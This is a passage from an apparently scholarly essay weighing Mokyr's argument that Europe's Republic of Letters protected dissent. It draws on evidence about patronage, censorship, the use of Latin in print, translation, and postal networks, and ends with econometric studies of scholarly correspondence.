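An idea needs some integration to survive, but very little. The 83 per cent survival rate for sealed states assumes that the manuscript somehow reached all five. If neither the author nor his manuscript can leave the state where he writes, only one authority's decision counts, so his book survives 30 per cent of the time and has 300 expected readers, however many other states exist. If he can find one open border and one willing patron, as Campanella and Chu did, the view that rivalry was enough is nearly right about survival, at least for a lifetime or two. Over longer periods, more readers usually mean more copies, so losing one matters less.

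Reaching readers abroad requires integration almost by definition. The harder question is how much connection was enough, and which kinds did the work.

Mokyr adds reward to the argument. This addition is persuasive for mathematicians and astronomers but less so for heretics. Servetus and Bruno can hardly have expected their books to bring them rewards, and Mokyr himself accepts that many authors believed they were serving truth or justice. He also points out that the market for political and social ideas had looser standards than the market for science, and depended more on rhetoric, religion and political interests. He thinks force matters most where the evidence cannot settle a question. If so, peer judgement gave the least protection in religion and politics, where authors were most likely to need it.

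Hume's career shows both the strength and the limits of the reward. He was refused a professorship in Scotland because of his atheism. But his essays were translated into French, German and Italian, and when he went to Paris in 1763 he was more famous there than he had expected. Payments from booksellers had by then made him "not only independent, but opulent", as he put it, so he did not need a university post. Yet even with wealth and international fame, he thought some dissent better left until after his death. He wrote his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* in about 1750 and kept them out of print for the rest of his life, along with essays on suicide and the immortality of the soul. His friend Adam Smith would not take responsibility for publishing the *Dialogues*, and the publisher William Strahan also declined. Hume's nephew published them in 1779, three years after Hume died.

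### India, China and chance

Mokyr's evidence that political fragmentation was insufficient comes largely from outside Europe. In the VoxEU column, he claims that India and the Middle East were politically divided through long stretches of their past, and that Africa was more divided still. None of them had a "Great Enrichment", the enormous rise in living standards that began in western Europe. If the facts are right, they count against the idea that rival states are enough to produce economic growth.

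These comparisons are much weaker evidence that the other regions lacked a shared audience. The regions differed from Europe in many other ways, and India had learned languages, such as Sanskrit and Persian, that crossed political borders. The column gives no evidence on how widely Indian scholars read one another or whether rulers competed to employ them. Mokyr does identify a missing channel in the Middle East, reporting that no one in the Ottoman Empire printed books in Arabic script before 1729. The comparisons also concern growth rather than dissent.

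China is his example of a large audience under one authority. He claims that its emperors meddled directly in scholarship, that candidates in the civil service examinations could not depart far from Confucian philosophy, and that banishment meant expulsion from the civilised world. Yet he also mentions the seventeenth-century *kaozheng* movement, a school of evidence-based research, and complains that it had little effect on the economy. So a unified empire did not prevent new methods of scholarship.

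He also does not think that division and shared learning together guaranteed the result. He describes Europe's arrangement as an emergent property, meaning an unplanned outcome of many people pursuing smaller aims. Once established, it tended to reinforce itself, because new instruments led to new science and new science led to better instruments. But he thinks conservative forces might have prevailed with different political and military luck.

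Mokyr (2006), in a draft of *The Market for Ideas and the Origins of Economic Growth*, writes that the reforms Enlightenment writers wanted looked "anything but inevitable" as late as the 1780s. He adds that the victory of Enlightenment ideas owed more to coercion than the philosophers would have liked. On the Continent, the guillotine and then Napoleon's armies enforced many of the new institutions, while in Britain the French Revolution provoked a conservative reaction that delayed reform. A shared world of learning helps explain why reformers in so many countries had similar ideas, but it explains much less about when they came to power.

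## The view that the Republic of Letters was too narrow and dependent to protect dissent

Mokyr argues that the Republic of Letters spread unorthodox ideas and gave their authors a reputation that a hostile ruler could not take away. Sceptics doubt that such a small community, funded largely by princes and churches, could do either for a real heretic. They draw on historians who mostly wrote before Mokyr's book, addressed other questions, and admired much about the scholars they studied.

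Daston (1991), in *The Ideal and Reality of the Republic of Letters in the Enlightenment*, called the Republic immaterial but real, because it "exercised dominion over thoughts and deeds". Scholars were supposed to criticise impartially, which she thinks encouraged them to distance themselves from friends and family, then from their compatriots, and by the early nineteenth century even from themselves. Few can have managed this completely, but in her view they did try. Impartiality could help a dissenter, since an impartial judge ignores what an author's neighbours say about him, but it could also make anyone with strong convictions look like a poor scholar.

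Scholten doubts that historians learn much by comparing the ideal with the reality. He asks whose ideal they mean, and notes that eighteenth-century writers projected theirs onto earlier centuries. His doubt seems right, because a community can fall well short of its principles and still be useful to a fugitive. Historians can learn more from what scholars did when someone's opinions were dangerous.

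### The price of entry

The Republic's citizens claimed to be equals, but a newcomer needed books and Latin, and preferably Greek, Hebrew and Arabic as well. In *Impolite Learning*, Goldgar (1995) reconstructed how the Republic worked between 1680 and 1750, largely from the unpublished letters of French Protestant exiles. Anthony Grafton, who reviewed her book for the London Review of Books, describes how German professors coped with the poverty that followed the Thirty Years War by lecturing from the printed auction catalogues of great Dutch libraries. They said a little about each title and passed on gossip about its author. Their students took hundreds of pages of notes on books they had never seen, and might learn that a book was scandalous without finding out what it argued.

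Women faced further obstacles. Some ran salons, as the Dames des Roches did in Poitiers, and later a few entered classical philology. Grafton's *A Sketch Map of a Lost Continent* stresses that learned men supported these women with surprising enthusiasm. But a woman who depends on a man's support to be heard cannot easily say things that offend him.

Mokyr can accept most of this because he treats the Republic as a market, and participants in a market don't have to be numerous or equal, or even think of themselves as members. According to *The Kingdom of Politesse*, an essay on the Paris salons, eighteenth-century French writers rarely emphasised the phrase "Republic of Letters", which they associated with erudition and pedantry. They were still in many ways the heirs of the older scholars. Evidence that Enlightenment writers lacked a common scholarly identity therefore does not show that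 they lacked a common audience.

Middlemen made this market more open than its membership suggests. In Holland, "correctors" such as Charles de la Motte and Prosper Marchand received manuscripts from distant authors, often strangers, and looked for printers to take them. They also advised on terms and tidied the text. Their main reward was being paid to read the proofs, so they had a reason to help authors who had no standing.

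Inequality could even make the network better at spreading ideas, but the network could still fail to protect their authors. When Galileo announced his telescopic discoveries in the *Sidereal Messenger*, critics and competitors in Italy attacked him. Johannes Kepler, the emperor's mathematician in Prague, then sent a detailed letter of support, which Grafton writes that Galileo valued highly. The letter was valuable because few others held Kepler's rank. It helped Galileo against rival mathematicians, but his fame abroad did not stop the Inquisition from condemning him in 1633.

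### Who paid the scholars

Patrons often knew what they wanted for their money. Grafton describes teams of Church historians who found patrons by promising to supply weapons for religious controversy. Athanasius Kircher, a Jesuit in Rome, published enormous illustrated volumes that reportedly found few buyers, but patrons supported him generously. Scholten cites the historian Mario Biagioli, who argued that Galileo shaped both his ideas and his career to suit the Medici court. If Biagioli is right, patronage affected what scholars thought as well as what they dared to print. Some scholars refused to serve any state or church because they expected to have to violate their consciences, and this refusal closed most official posts to them.

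Mokyr answered in the American Sociological Association Culture Section's *Symposium* (2020) that informal institutions such as the Republic mattered more for useful knowledge than the formal state did. He believes that early modern Europe found a way to reward sceptical and heterodox thinkers, which economists have long known is hard to do. A review of his book for the Independent Institute adds that patronage in most premodern societies discouraged disruptive ideas, so innovators needed encouragement from elsewhere.

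Joseph Scaliger's career at Leiden partly supports Mokyr. The university paid Scaliger more than its law professors and excused him from lecturing because he was a famous expert on chronology, the study of when ancient events happened. While doing this work, he found an Egyptian list of dynasties that began before the biblical date of the Creation. The discovery was alarming for a devout Calvinist at a Calvinist university, and Scaliger could not explain it, but he published it anyway.

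A scholar's dependence on a ruler could also help other people. Isaac Casaubon, another Calvinist scholar, had studied Jewish texts in London with Jacob Barnet, a learned Italian Jew. The Oxford authorities planned to convert Barnet publicly to Christianity. When he ran away, they locked him in the university jail. Casaubon appealed to King James I, who had Barnet released and put on a ship to France, where he became an expert on Jewish matters at the royal court. Without access to the king, Casaubon could have done little for Barnet.

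These cases suggest a limit to Mokyr's answer. Competing patrons protect an opinion if at least one of them finds it useful or does not mind it. A Protestant attack on the papacy was heresy in Rome, but a Protestant prince might pay for it. Sebastian Castellio's argument that no state should punish belief was much less attractive to patrons, since every confession wanted to keep that power. Competition among patrons does little for a dissenter whose views offend all of them, even if the dissenter has a good reputation among scholars.

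### Manners and what they ruled out

Goldgar's main thesis is that scholars of this period came to care more about how people conducted a debate and less about its content. The market for learned books was shrinking, fashionable writers mocked pedants, and religious quarrels proved impossible to settle. Scholars could still agree on courtesy. Editors promised to keep their journals neutral in religion and politics and to stop reviewers from insulting authors, but they often broke these promises.

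One of Goldgar's stories shows how seriously scholars took good form. In 1707 a former monk named Frédéric-Auguste Gabillon turned up in London claiming to be Jean Le Clerc, a famous scholar and journal editor in Holland. Huguenot ministers fed him. He cheated a bookseller out of a substantial sum, and invited his hosts to dinner at an inn and disappeared before the bill came. The real Le Clerc pretended to be amused, but organised a private campaign to protect his name. She thinks stopping this kind of misconduct seemed more urgent to scholars than settling the authority of the Bible.

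A community with these priorities may be a poor refuge for heretics, who tend to raise subjects that end polite conversation. Grafton mentions young men who lost their jobs and homes and ended in poverty after reading the story of the Fall as an allegory of sexual intercourse. Fellow scholars drove them out, though Grafton thinks the same scholars would have defended them if they had respected the Republic's rules of decorum. This is the sceptics' best evidence, because the scholarly community itself did the suppressing, without any prince or inquisitor having to act.

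Grafton nevertheless thinks Goldgar's sources misled her. Scholars' letters are full of gossip, compliments and complaints about bad behaviour, as academics' letters are today, but in print the same people argued passionately about Spinoza's ethics, Bayle's scepticism and Richard Simon's criticism of the Bible. Haugen (2016), in *Controversy, Competition, and Insult in the Republic of Letters*, reports that the newest research has found few polite gentlemen and many "cranks, theologians, and professors". If so, manners cannot have kept religion out of scholarly debate, though they may still have affected who could raise a difficult question, in what language, and before what audience.

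The case of the Dutch scholar Isaac Vossius fits this narrower claim. Since Scaliger's time, experts in chronology had admitted to each other that they could not fix the dates of early history, in letters and conversation or deep inside huge Latin treatises that few people read. In the late 1650s Vossius helped get a Jesuit history of China reprinted in Amsterdam. It dated China's beginning so early that only the Greek version of the Old Testament, which has a longer timescale than the Hebrew, left room for it after the Flood. He then argued for the Greek dates in a pamphlet, first in Latin and then in Dutch. Other scholars had weighed the same evidence for decades without causing a scandal, but the pamphlet provoked a series of refutations. Grafton counts Vossius among those who could change the Republic's rules only by enduring abuse and exclusion.

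Mokyr's description of a market is a good reply about readers. Buyers did not need an author to be polite, and each refutation made Vossius's argument more widely known. But an author's reputation depended on other scholars, who cared a great deal about manners. A mathematician could easily satisfy them, because a proof contains nothing impolite, but a critic of the Bible had to choose between saying less than he thought and losing some of the esteem that was supposed to protect him.

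### Catholics and Protestants

According to Scholten, some historians of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries believe that the Reformation ended the open exchange that the Republic stood for. Universities divided along confessional lines, and Daston writes that loyalty to Protestantism or Catholicism was culturally more compelling than loyalty to a nation. Many of the most learned scholars did their research largely to help their own church win. Even the Huguenots, who had fled religious persecution in France, disagreed bitterly among themselves about whether their churches could demand orthodoxy from Protestant writers or censor them.

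But scholars did cross the religious divide. A long series of Vatican librarians admitted Protestants as freely as Catholics. Scaliger believed the pope was the Antichrist, but he told his students to respect Cardinal Cesare Baronio's Catholic history of the church, because "every history is good".

Hostility sometimes improved the scholarship, too. Casaubon set out to dissect Cardinal Baronio's history at enormous length. Among the texts he examined was the Hermetica, philosophical writings supposedly by Hermes, a pagan sage who had anticipated Christian truths. Casaubon was convinced in advance that neither Baronio nor Hermes could have written in good faith, but he argued from the language of the texts and showed that their author had lived much later than people thought. A united church would have had less reason to look for this mistake. Catholics who detested Casaubon's motives could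 still check his Greek, and these common standards made his result hard for them to ignore, as in the dispute over the shape of the earth.

Division helped people less when both sides disliked them. Jean Hardouin, a Jesuit expert on ancient coins, decided that nearly all the Greek and Latin classics were thirteenth-century forgeries by a sect of atheists. His theory was wrong, and it shocked both Protestants and Catholics. Many critics then blamed the whole Jesuit order for one man's opinions. Colleagues who expect to share the blame for an eccentric have a reason to keep him quiet, and this pressure grows as news of scandals travels further. In the survival formula, links between scholars can raise the correlation between condemnations of an idea, even when the scholars' rulers are at war.

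### Wages, coal and respect for merchants

Economic historians have a separate objection to Mokyr. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), Robert Allen argued that Britain industrialised first because its wages were high and its coal was cheap. A machine that saved labour by using more fuel or equipment could therefore pay for itself in Britain but lose money in France or India. On this account, a French inventor as learned as an English one could still have no reason to build the machine.

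Deirdre McCloskey argued in *Bourgeois Dignity* (2010) that the effects of prices and resources were far too small to explain the rise in living standards. She thought the decisive change was in how people talked about merchants and inventors, whom north-western Europeans began to respect and leave free to try things. Mokyr has adopted her term for the rise, the "Great Enrichment", in preference to the better-known "Great Divergence", which describes how far some regions moved ahead of others. But her theory puts much less weight than his on a small learned elite.

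Mokyr is also mainly interested in growth. In *Culture, Growth, and Economic Thought*, Mokyr (2017) describes his book as mostly an attempt to explain the roots of the "Industrial Enlightenment", his name for the eighteenth-century movement to put natural knowledge to practical use. If Allen is right, that movement mattered less than Mokyr believes, although building the machines still required technical knowledge.

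Whether the Republic helped dissenters doesn't depend on what caused the Industrial Revolution. Even if coal and wages explain all of it, Castellio's book still survived in Basel, and Vico could read about Spinoza in Naples.

The objection further weakens Mokyr's comparison with India and the Middle East, since those regions may have stayed poor because they lacked Britain's combination of wages and coal. The claim about dissent then has to rest on direct evidence of what happened to condemned ideas.

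### Where the three positions part

The three positions imply different fates for a condemned book. If rivalry was enough, the book's survival should have depended mainly on whether some ruler tolerated it, and the author's connections should have mattered little. If Mokyr is right, condemned books should have found readers mostly in places that scholarly letters, journals and booksellers reached. If the sceptics are right, those channels should have carried astronomy and editions of the classics much better than heresy, which should have spread through smugglers and hack printers outside respectable scholarly circles. Choosing between these positions therefore depends largely on whether Latin, letters and the book trade carried condemned ideas across borders.

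They also differ over whether more connection always helps. In Mokyr's diagram, if authority remains divided, a larger audience can only increase the number of new ideas. The young men who misread the story of the Fall are hard to fit into this account, because the people who ruined them belonged to that audience. Such dissenters might have been better off in a town where nobody knew what other scholars in Europe thought of them.

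## What Latin did for ideas that crossed borders

The Catholic Church put Niccolò Machiavelli's works on the Index, and his *Prince* also faced a language barrier in many countries. Burke (2005), in *Lost (and Found) in Translation*, reports that nobody translated it into Spanish in the sixteenth or seventeenth century, or into English until 1640. But publishers in the Netherlands issued the book in Latin, so educated Spaniards and Englishmen could read it if they could get a copy. Italian Protestant refugees in Basel also translated Machiavelli into Latin. A condemned author could therefore reach foreign readers through Latin, but only those who had been taught the language.

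### A language everyone had to learn

By the sixteenth century hardly anyone in Europe grew up speaking Latin, and nearly all scholars learned it from teachers and books. Waquet, in *Latin or, the Empire of a Sign*, traces its long dominance to the humanists, who made it the language of schools, and to the Catholic Church, which used it for worship. Waquet also discusses how much scholars varied in their ability to write and speak it. Someone who spoke it badly could still follow a foreign debate in print.

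*Latein als Lingua franca im deutschen Sprachdenken des 17. und 18. Jahrhunderts* (Roelcke, 2019) describes how German writers disagreed about whether Latin was a good common language. Carl Gustav von Hille claimed that Latin would take a traveller through all of Europe, as Arabic would through all of Asia. Andreas Rivinus complained of living under a "Latin monarchy". Johann Joachim Becher observed in 1674 that people did not consider a man learned if he had no Latin, because he lacked the means to become learned. Universities enforced this expectation. At Leipzig, according to Christian Weise in 1681, even a scholar with a degree had to give a speech in Latin to join the faculty.

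Latin also gave printers a larger market. A press could turn out several hundred or even several thousand copies of a book, more than its own town would buy. Fischer (2010), in *The Book Market*, describes how the Nuremberg printer Anton Koberger set up branches in Paris, Lyon and Basel, and explains that firms could sell abroad because so much of what they printed was in Latin. *Learning and the Market Place* uses the accounts of large publishers such as Christophe Plantin of Antwerp to trace their business across the German-speaking lands, France, Switzerland, the Low Countries and northern Italy, and later in England and Central Europe. Mokyr's argument about fixed costs applies here, since a treatise with a dozen likely buyers in each town could pay for itself if it sold in enough towns.

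### From the vernacular into Latin

Burke found nearly 1,200 translations from vernacular languages into Latin between 1500 and 1800, whereas historians usually study translation out of Latin. Most were religious or scientific books, by authors as different as Calvin and Galileo, but translators also put histories, travel books and even *Paradise Lost* into Latin. German speakers did much of this work, and Burke has identified at least 161 German-speaking translators.

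Galileo wrote in Latin early in his career and then switched to Italian to reach more readers at home. A German admirer who could not read Italian wrote to him in protest. Translators soon solved the problem by putting Galileo into Latin rather than German. Isaac Newton made the same change, publishing the *Principia* in Latin and the *Opticks* in English. Burke thinks Newton was by then confident that someone would soon translate the *Opticks*.

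Some authors' work did not spread abroad. P. C. Hooft was one of the leading historians of the seventeenth century, but he wrote in Dutch, and Burke knows of no translation of his history into any other language.

Nearly 1,200 translations into Latin in three centuries is about four a year, very few compared with the number of books that authors originally wrote in Latin. But a single Latin version could serve readers in every country, whereas a German translation of Galileo would have been little use to a Pole or a Swede.

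### How much print was in Latin

The best evidence on Latin's share of print comes from the Universal Short Title Catalogue (USTC), a University of St Andrews database intended to list every known book printed in Europe in roughly the first two centuries of printing. In *Language, Knowledge, and Growth* (2021), Binzel, Link and Ramachandran used more than 350,000 of its entries, up to 1600, and found that the vernacular share rose from about 30 per cent at the start of the sixteenth century to almost 60 per cent at the end, with a sharp jump after Luther's break with Rome. An unsigned blog post, Second Renaissance's *The Death of Latin?* (2025), extends the count to 1700 with 1.6 million entries. For the eighteenth century, Fischer gives figures for the German-speaking lands.

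| Period | Area | Latin share of titles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1470s | Europe | 79% | Second Renaissance |
| About 1500 | Europe | roughly 70% | Binzel and colleagues |
| About 1600 | Europe | just over 40% | Binzel and colleagues |
| Whole period to 1700 | Europe | 31% | Second Renaissance |
| 1740 | German-speaking lands | about 28% | Fischer |
| 1800 | German-speaking lands | barely 4% | Fischer |

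Latin's share of printed books was falling long before the number of Latin books did. Second Renaissance counts about 15,000 Latin editions in the 1550s, 37,000 in the 1660s and still 33,000 in the 1690s. German overtook Latin in the 1670s because German printing grew so fast.

These figures are a poor guide to how many people read each book. The USTC has no data on print runs, so a dissertation that only the examiners read counts as much as a popular catechism. University publications make up about 29 per cent of the Latin editions to 1700, so the count probably exaggerates Latin's share of reading. One large advantage of the database over national catalogues is that it includes books found only abroad. According to ProQuest, 30 per cent of the French books that the St Andrews team registered turned up only in collections outside France.

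Fischer's figures may have the opposite bias. His dates match those of Rudolf Jentzsch's 1912 study, which used the Leipzig book-fair catalogues for Easter 1740, 1770 and 1800 and is listed in the bibliography of Tharsen's *Digitizing the Messkataloge*. If Fischer's numbers come from that study, they describe the books that publishers offered to the trade. Olms' *Frankfurt and Leipzig Book-Fair Catalogues* calls such lists a unique overview of German production, but they presumably left out most dissertations, which were usually in Latin. The table is therefore unreliable as a single continuous series.

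A third count, Research Fragments' *German vs. Latin printing, 1450-1700* (2014), found that German rose sharply relative to Latin in the German lands at the Reformation, but that the two languages' shares changed only modestly between 1530 and 1700. The count leaves out single-sheet prints, which were often in German, and the sixteenth-century catalogue it uses records the language of fewer than half its titles. Still, together with Fischer's figures, it suggests that much of Latin's decline in Germany came in the eighteenth century.

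### More readers abroad, fewer at home

A simple model shows why an author might prefer Latin in one century and his own language in the next. Suppose that there are $n$ countries, each with its own language. Each has $L$ people who read both Latin and the local language, and $V$ people who read only the local language. A Latin book can reach $nL$ readers, and a vernacular book $L + V$. Latin therefore reaches more people when

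$$(n - 1)L > V$$

Suppose ten countries each have 1,000 people who read Latin and 5,000 who read only the vernacular. A book in Latin can reach 10,000 readers, and a book in one country's vernacular can reach 6,000. If schooling doubles the number who read only the vernacular to 10,000 per country, the vernacular book can reach 11,000 readers, while the Latin book can still reach 10,000. This may be much of what happened in the seventeenth century, when Latin's share of books fell but the number of Latin books did not. An author who publishes in the vernacular and then finds a Latin translator, as Galileo did, can reach both the 10,000 Latin readers and the 10,000 people in his own country who read only the vernacular.

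The model does not account for who could write. Binzel and colleagues compared Latin and vernacular titles printed in the same cities before and after 1517. Vernacular printing gained more new authors than Latin printing, and more works by authors from humble backgrounds. It also covered more subjects, including agriculture, economics and news. These differences may partly reflect the Reformation's other effects on city life. To check, the researchers removed every city that became Protestant, then every Catholic city within 100 kilometres of a Protestant one. The remaining cities showed a similar pattern, though somewhat later.

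The researchers also connect vernacular printing with economic growth. Cities that printed more in the vernacular between 1518 and 1600 grew faster in the following century. Growing cities may have wanted more vernacular books, so the researchers used the distance between each city's spoken language and Latin as a source of variation in vernacular printing. A language close to Latin could borrow its words and grammar more easily, which made it easier to standardise and print. On this estimate, the difference between Bamberg's 100 vernacular titles and Valencia's 905 corresponds to 17 per cent more growth. The researchers add "if taken at face value". This caution is warranted because a city's spoken language might be correlated with other local advantages. If the result holds, the shift away from Latin helped Europe's economy, which is a problem for the view that a common scholarly language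 caused growth.

### What the authorities let pass in Latin

Rulers who feared unrest had less reason to worry about a book that only the learned could read. Two Dutch cases suggest that they sometimes treated books in Latin more leniently. Adriaan Koerbagh, whom Burke describes as a follower of Spinoza, argued that the biblical word for "devil" meant only "accuser" or "libeller". He published his criticism of religion in Dutch. Amsterdam imprisoned him in 1668, and he died in prison the following year. Spinoza published his own attack on the Bible's authority, the *Theological-Political Treatise*, anonymously and in Latin in 1670. When he learned that somebody was about to print a Dutch translation, he wrote to his friend Jarig Jelles in February 1671 to ask him to stop it, saying that the authorities would certainly ban a Dutch edition.

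Spinoza's letter is good evidence of what a well-informed author expected, but weaker evidence about the authorities, who also banned the Latin book in 1674. Two cases are also too few to separate the effect of language from differences between the books and in their authors' caution or luck. The chronologists' Latin treatises seem to fit the same pattern, but Isaac Vossius's scandalous pamphlet also came out first in Latin, so the fact that it was short and easy to read may have mattered more than its language.

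Latin did not protect everyone. Michael Servetus wrote in Latin, and Geneva still burned him. In 1616 the Church suspended Copernicus's Latin treatise pending correction. Censors concerned with doctrine rather than public order wanted to control learned readers in particular, because those readers became the next generation of priests and professors.

Where the authorities made an exception for Latin, writing in it helped an idea survive and reach scholars abroad, but kept it from most of the author's neighbours. Dutch readers without Latin had to wait until 1693, sixteen years after Spinoza's death, for a printed translation of his *Treatise*. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, in *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire*, emphasise that Luther had deliberately chosen German to draw ordinary people into theological argument. Religious printing in German rose immediately,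 even in Catholic cities, where his opponents presumably had to reply in the language their public could read. Luther gained followers on a scale that a Latin controversy could hardly have produced, but his quarrel with the authorities also became much more dangerous.

### When scholars stopped writing Latin

If exchange across borders depended on Latin, it should have shrunk as Latin declined. Some people at the time feared that it would. EHNE reports that the mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert, introducing the French *Encyclopédie*, regretted that learned Europe would lose its common language and be divided by many languages. In 1763 the German philosopher Georg Friedrich Meier asked whether the change would help or harm scholarship. Roelcke thinks he worried that German learning might become provincial. In 1779 Friedrich Gedike wrote that a German philosopher who knew the resources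 of his own language found it difficult to write in Latin at all.

French took over part of Latin's role. After 1685 Huguenot publishers in the Dutch Republic sold French books and journals across Europe, and Bibliopolis, a Dutch history of the book, credits them with exploiting the language's new international position. In 1745 the Berlin Academy made French its working language. J. H. S. Formey, a member, explained that "the limits of Latin country have visibly narrowed". But Burke concludes that French never completely replaced Latin.

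Translators spread many of the ideas that Latin did not. Before 1650 few people translated English books into any language but Dutch, because few foreigners read English. In the eighteenth century Germany alone had more than 530 known translators of English texts, some of whom worked from French versions. Huguenot exiles were especially useful, among them Pierre Coste, who translated Locke and Newton into French. Burke believes translators kept the Republic of Letters from fragmenting in the seventeenth century.

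The available evidence suggests that exchange grew as Latin lost its standing. The Republic grew an estimated tenfold in the century after 1680, and Fischer describes an upturn in Europe's scientific community that "no longer depended on communication in Latin" and relied on intensive correspondence. Dutch publishers did print fewer books in French in the second half of the century. Bibliopolis attributes this partly to a stagnant economy and partly to looser controls inside France, which gave French authors less need of a foreign press. If so, the decline partly reflected greater freedom to publish.

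This is fairly strong evidence that Latin was no longer necessary by 1750, but much weaker evidence about 1550, when there were no learned journals, the post was worse and fewer scholars knew French. Even with better substitutes, exchange might have grown faster still if everyone had kept Latin.

Translations carried ideas abroad less reliably than Latin originals did. Someone had to decide that a book was worth translating, which put authors like Hooft at a disadvantage. Spain translated relatively few foreign books, and fewer in the seventeenth century than in the sixteenth. Translators also cut and "improved" books, often without telling the reader. Jan Glazemaker reduced the travels of the Portuguese writer Fernão Mendes Pinto from 1,200 pages to 280, and the Polish translator of Castiglione's *Courtier* removed the ladies from the conversation, saying that Polish ladies would not understand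 it. Changes like these could remove the dissent from a book before it reached foreign readers.

Giving up Latin was less of a sacrifice inside Germany, because a book in German could pass from Saxony to Prussia, or from a Catholic territory to a Protestant one, without a translator. Second Renaissance argues that German became the common language of a politically divided region. If so, German united readers living under many authorities into one audience, as Latin had done for scholars, over a smaller area but with many more readers.

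### Europe without Rome

Europe shared Latin because the Roman Empire spread it and the Church kept it in use. Scheidel nevertheless argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Rome's most important contribution was to disappear for good. Rome had ruled more than 80 per cent of Europe's people, and no later power ruled more than about 20 per cent. He considers this lasting political division the most important precondition of modern economic growth.

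Yet Scheidel accepts that Rome's cultural legacy gave later Europe some unity it would otherwise have lacked, and that this helped people, goods, capital and ideas to cross borders. He thinks Christianity was probably the most influential part of that legacy, since it held medieval societies together, though it later deepened their divisions. He therefore asks whether Europe would have developed as it did without the Roman Empire. According to *What if Christianity never existed?*, Tony Jones's (2020) review of the book, part of Scheidel's answer is that without the Christianity that won out in the Roman world, the West would have lost Latin as a unifying force, and Europe would probably have fragmented further and faster.

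Scheidel usually tests such questions with what he calls a "minimal rewrite", changing as little of the record as he plausibly can and asking whether the outcome would have been different. He examines seven moments between the sixth century and Napoleon when a new empire might have arisen, and finds no small change that would probably have produced one. A Europe without Rome needs a much earlier change. He thinks Rome's rise was already hard to prevent from the third century BCE, so anyone who removes it has to guess at some two thousand years of consequences. He admits that the question leads towards "runaway conjecture".

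Even if we knew how dissent would have fared without Latin Christianity, that would not settle whether rivalry needed a common culture. Removing Latin Christianity would take away a link between scholars and divide Europe further, but it would also remove the Church, the body best placed to organise censorship across borders. We could not tell which of these changes had made dissent do better or worse.

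Other regions provide a more limited test. Binzel and colleagues compare Latin with Sanskrit in South Asia and with Standard Arabic, which educated people also used while speaking another language at home. A region therefore did not need a Roman past to have a common learned language, and such a language did not by itself produce Europe's results. Without Rome, Europe might have used another language in place of Latin, perhaps Greek.

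## What letters, universities and academies carried, and how easily the network broke

A scholar who knew Latin could read a foreign colleague's argument only if someone delivered it. Letters carried many such arguments, and professors took their knowledge with them when they moved between universities. From the seventeenth century, academies also linked members in different countries. Economists have recently reconstructed these links from collections of letters and membership lists, and have tried to measure their value.

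### Getting a letter delivered

People sent letters with travellers, such as students, merchants or diplomats, or by a postal service if one was open to them. Posts depended on relay stations where riders changed horses, and many began as services for a ruler's own messages. When the English crown opened its post to the public in 1635, it charged twopence for a single sheet going less than 80 miles, fourpence up to 140 miles, and sixpence beyond that within England. Sixpence was around half a day's pay for a labourer, and the recipient usually paid. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues) describes how Britain kept expensive charges based on distance until 1840, when it introduced a uniform rate of one penny.

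Henry Oldenburg, the Royal Society's secretary, corresponded with at least thirty people by his own count and could not easily afford the postage. He had foreign letters addressed to "Monsieur Grubendol", an anagram of his name, at the office of a secretary of state. The office paid the postage, and in return Oldenburg passed on any political news. The government still imprisoned him in the Tower of London for about two months in the summer of 1667, during England's war with the Dutch, apparently because he had criticised the conduct of the war in letters abroad.

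Oldenburg connected people who never met. In 1661 he visited Spinoza near Leiden, and afterwards sent him a book by Robert Boyle. Spinoza replied with a long criticism of Boyle's conclusions from an experiment on saltpetre, and Oldenburg passed on Boyle's answers. In 1673, during another war with the Dutch, the anatomist Reinier de Graaf, who already had a reputation among scholars, wrote from Delft to recommend Leeuwenhoek, an unknown draper who made excellent microscopes. Oldenburg printed Leeuwenhoek's observations the same year.

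Thirty scholars who all want to hear from one another need 435 correspondences, but only thirty if each writes to an intermediary like Oldenburg. They then all depend on him. After Oldenburg died in 1677, the *Philosophical Transactions* continued for less than two years and then stopped until 1683. An intermediary may also keep things to himself. *A Sketch Map of a Lost Continent* cites Noel Malcolm's argument that the secrecy of the Jesuit Athanasius Kircher conflicted with the Republic's principles.

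Cervellati, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of the Knowledge Economy*, estimated how the English postal reform of 1635 affected correspondence. They used about 56,000 letters by roughly 9,000 correspondents, covering England and Wales between 1570 and 1769. Because the reform opened existing postal routes to the public, they could compare the change in the places it affected most with the change elsewhere. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out lasting differences between places. They found that the reform substantially increased correspondence, particularly between scholars and professionals, and increased letters about useful knowledge. They also report effects on innovation.

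England and Wales had a single crown before and after the reform, so the result suggests that better connections can increase the exchange of useful knowledge without more political division. There is less reason to expect that they help dissent, because a royal post also gave the government more private letters to open.

### When letters reached a new place

Melillo and colleagues examined correspondence across Europe, mainly using Electronic Enlightenment, an Oxford digital collection of 81,765 letters among 10,497 correspondents between 1600 and 1850. They used the 51,519 letters they could connect to a place in Europe and assigned them to the study's 1,453 grid cells, each about one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude. They counted applied scientists and inventors using a database of people notable enough to have an entry in Wikipedia or its sister project Wikidata.

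The researchers combined family trees with postal maps to separate the effect of the letters from a place's existing promise. Suppose a baroness near Hanover has a cousin in Paris who was already corresponding with members of the Republic when she was born. Years later, a new postal route shortens the journey between them. The baroness did not choose her cousin, and nobody built the route for her, so a sudden interest in science is unlikely to explain both the shorter journey and the letters that follow.

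A new postal route also helps everyone else in her town, so the researchers controlled for each place's postal distance from the nearest place already in the network. They could then compare places with similar postal access, only some of which gained a shorter path to well-connected relatives. Economists call this kind of outside variation an instrument.

Aristocrats were no more than a fifth of the correspondents, and only 668 of the 175,377 in the family trees sent or received any of the letters. But having a relative in the Republic within three steps on the family tree raised an aristocrat's probability of belonging to it two decades later by about one percentage point, when the usual rate of joining was well under a tenth of a percentage point per decade.

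The instrument is clever, but people with a shorter route to rich relatives might receive money from them as well as learned letters, or a recommendation for an engineer to drain the estate. Some of the measured effect would then come from family ties in general rather than from the letters.

The table gives the estimated percentage change in the number of applied scientists for a 1 per cent increase in letters, after adding one to both counts to include places with zero scientists or letters. Standard errors are in brackets.

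| When the scientists were active | Simple comparison | Using kinship and postal routes |
|---|---|---|
| Two decades before the letters | −0.004 (0.008) | 0.225 (0.152) |
| Same decade | −0.001 (0.010) | 0.304 (0.182) |
| One decade later | 0.022 (0.010) | 0.332 (0.176) |
| Two decades later | 0.029 (0.011) | 0.389 (0.163) |
| Three decades later | 0.042 (0.011) | 0.453 (0.173) |

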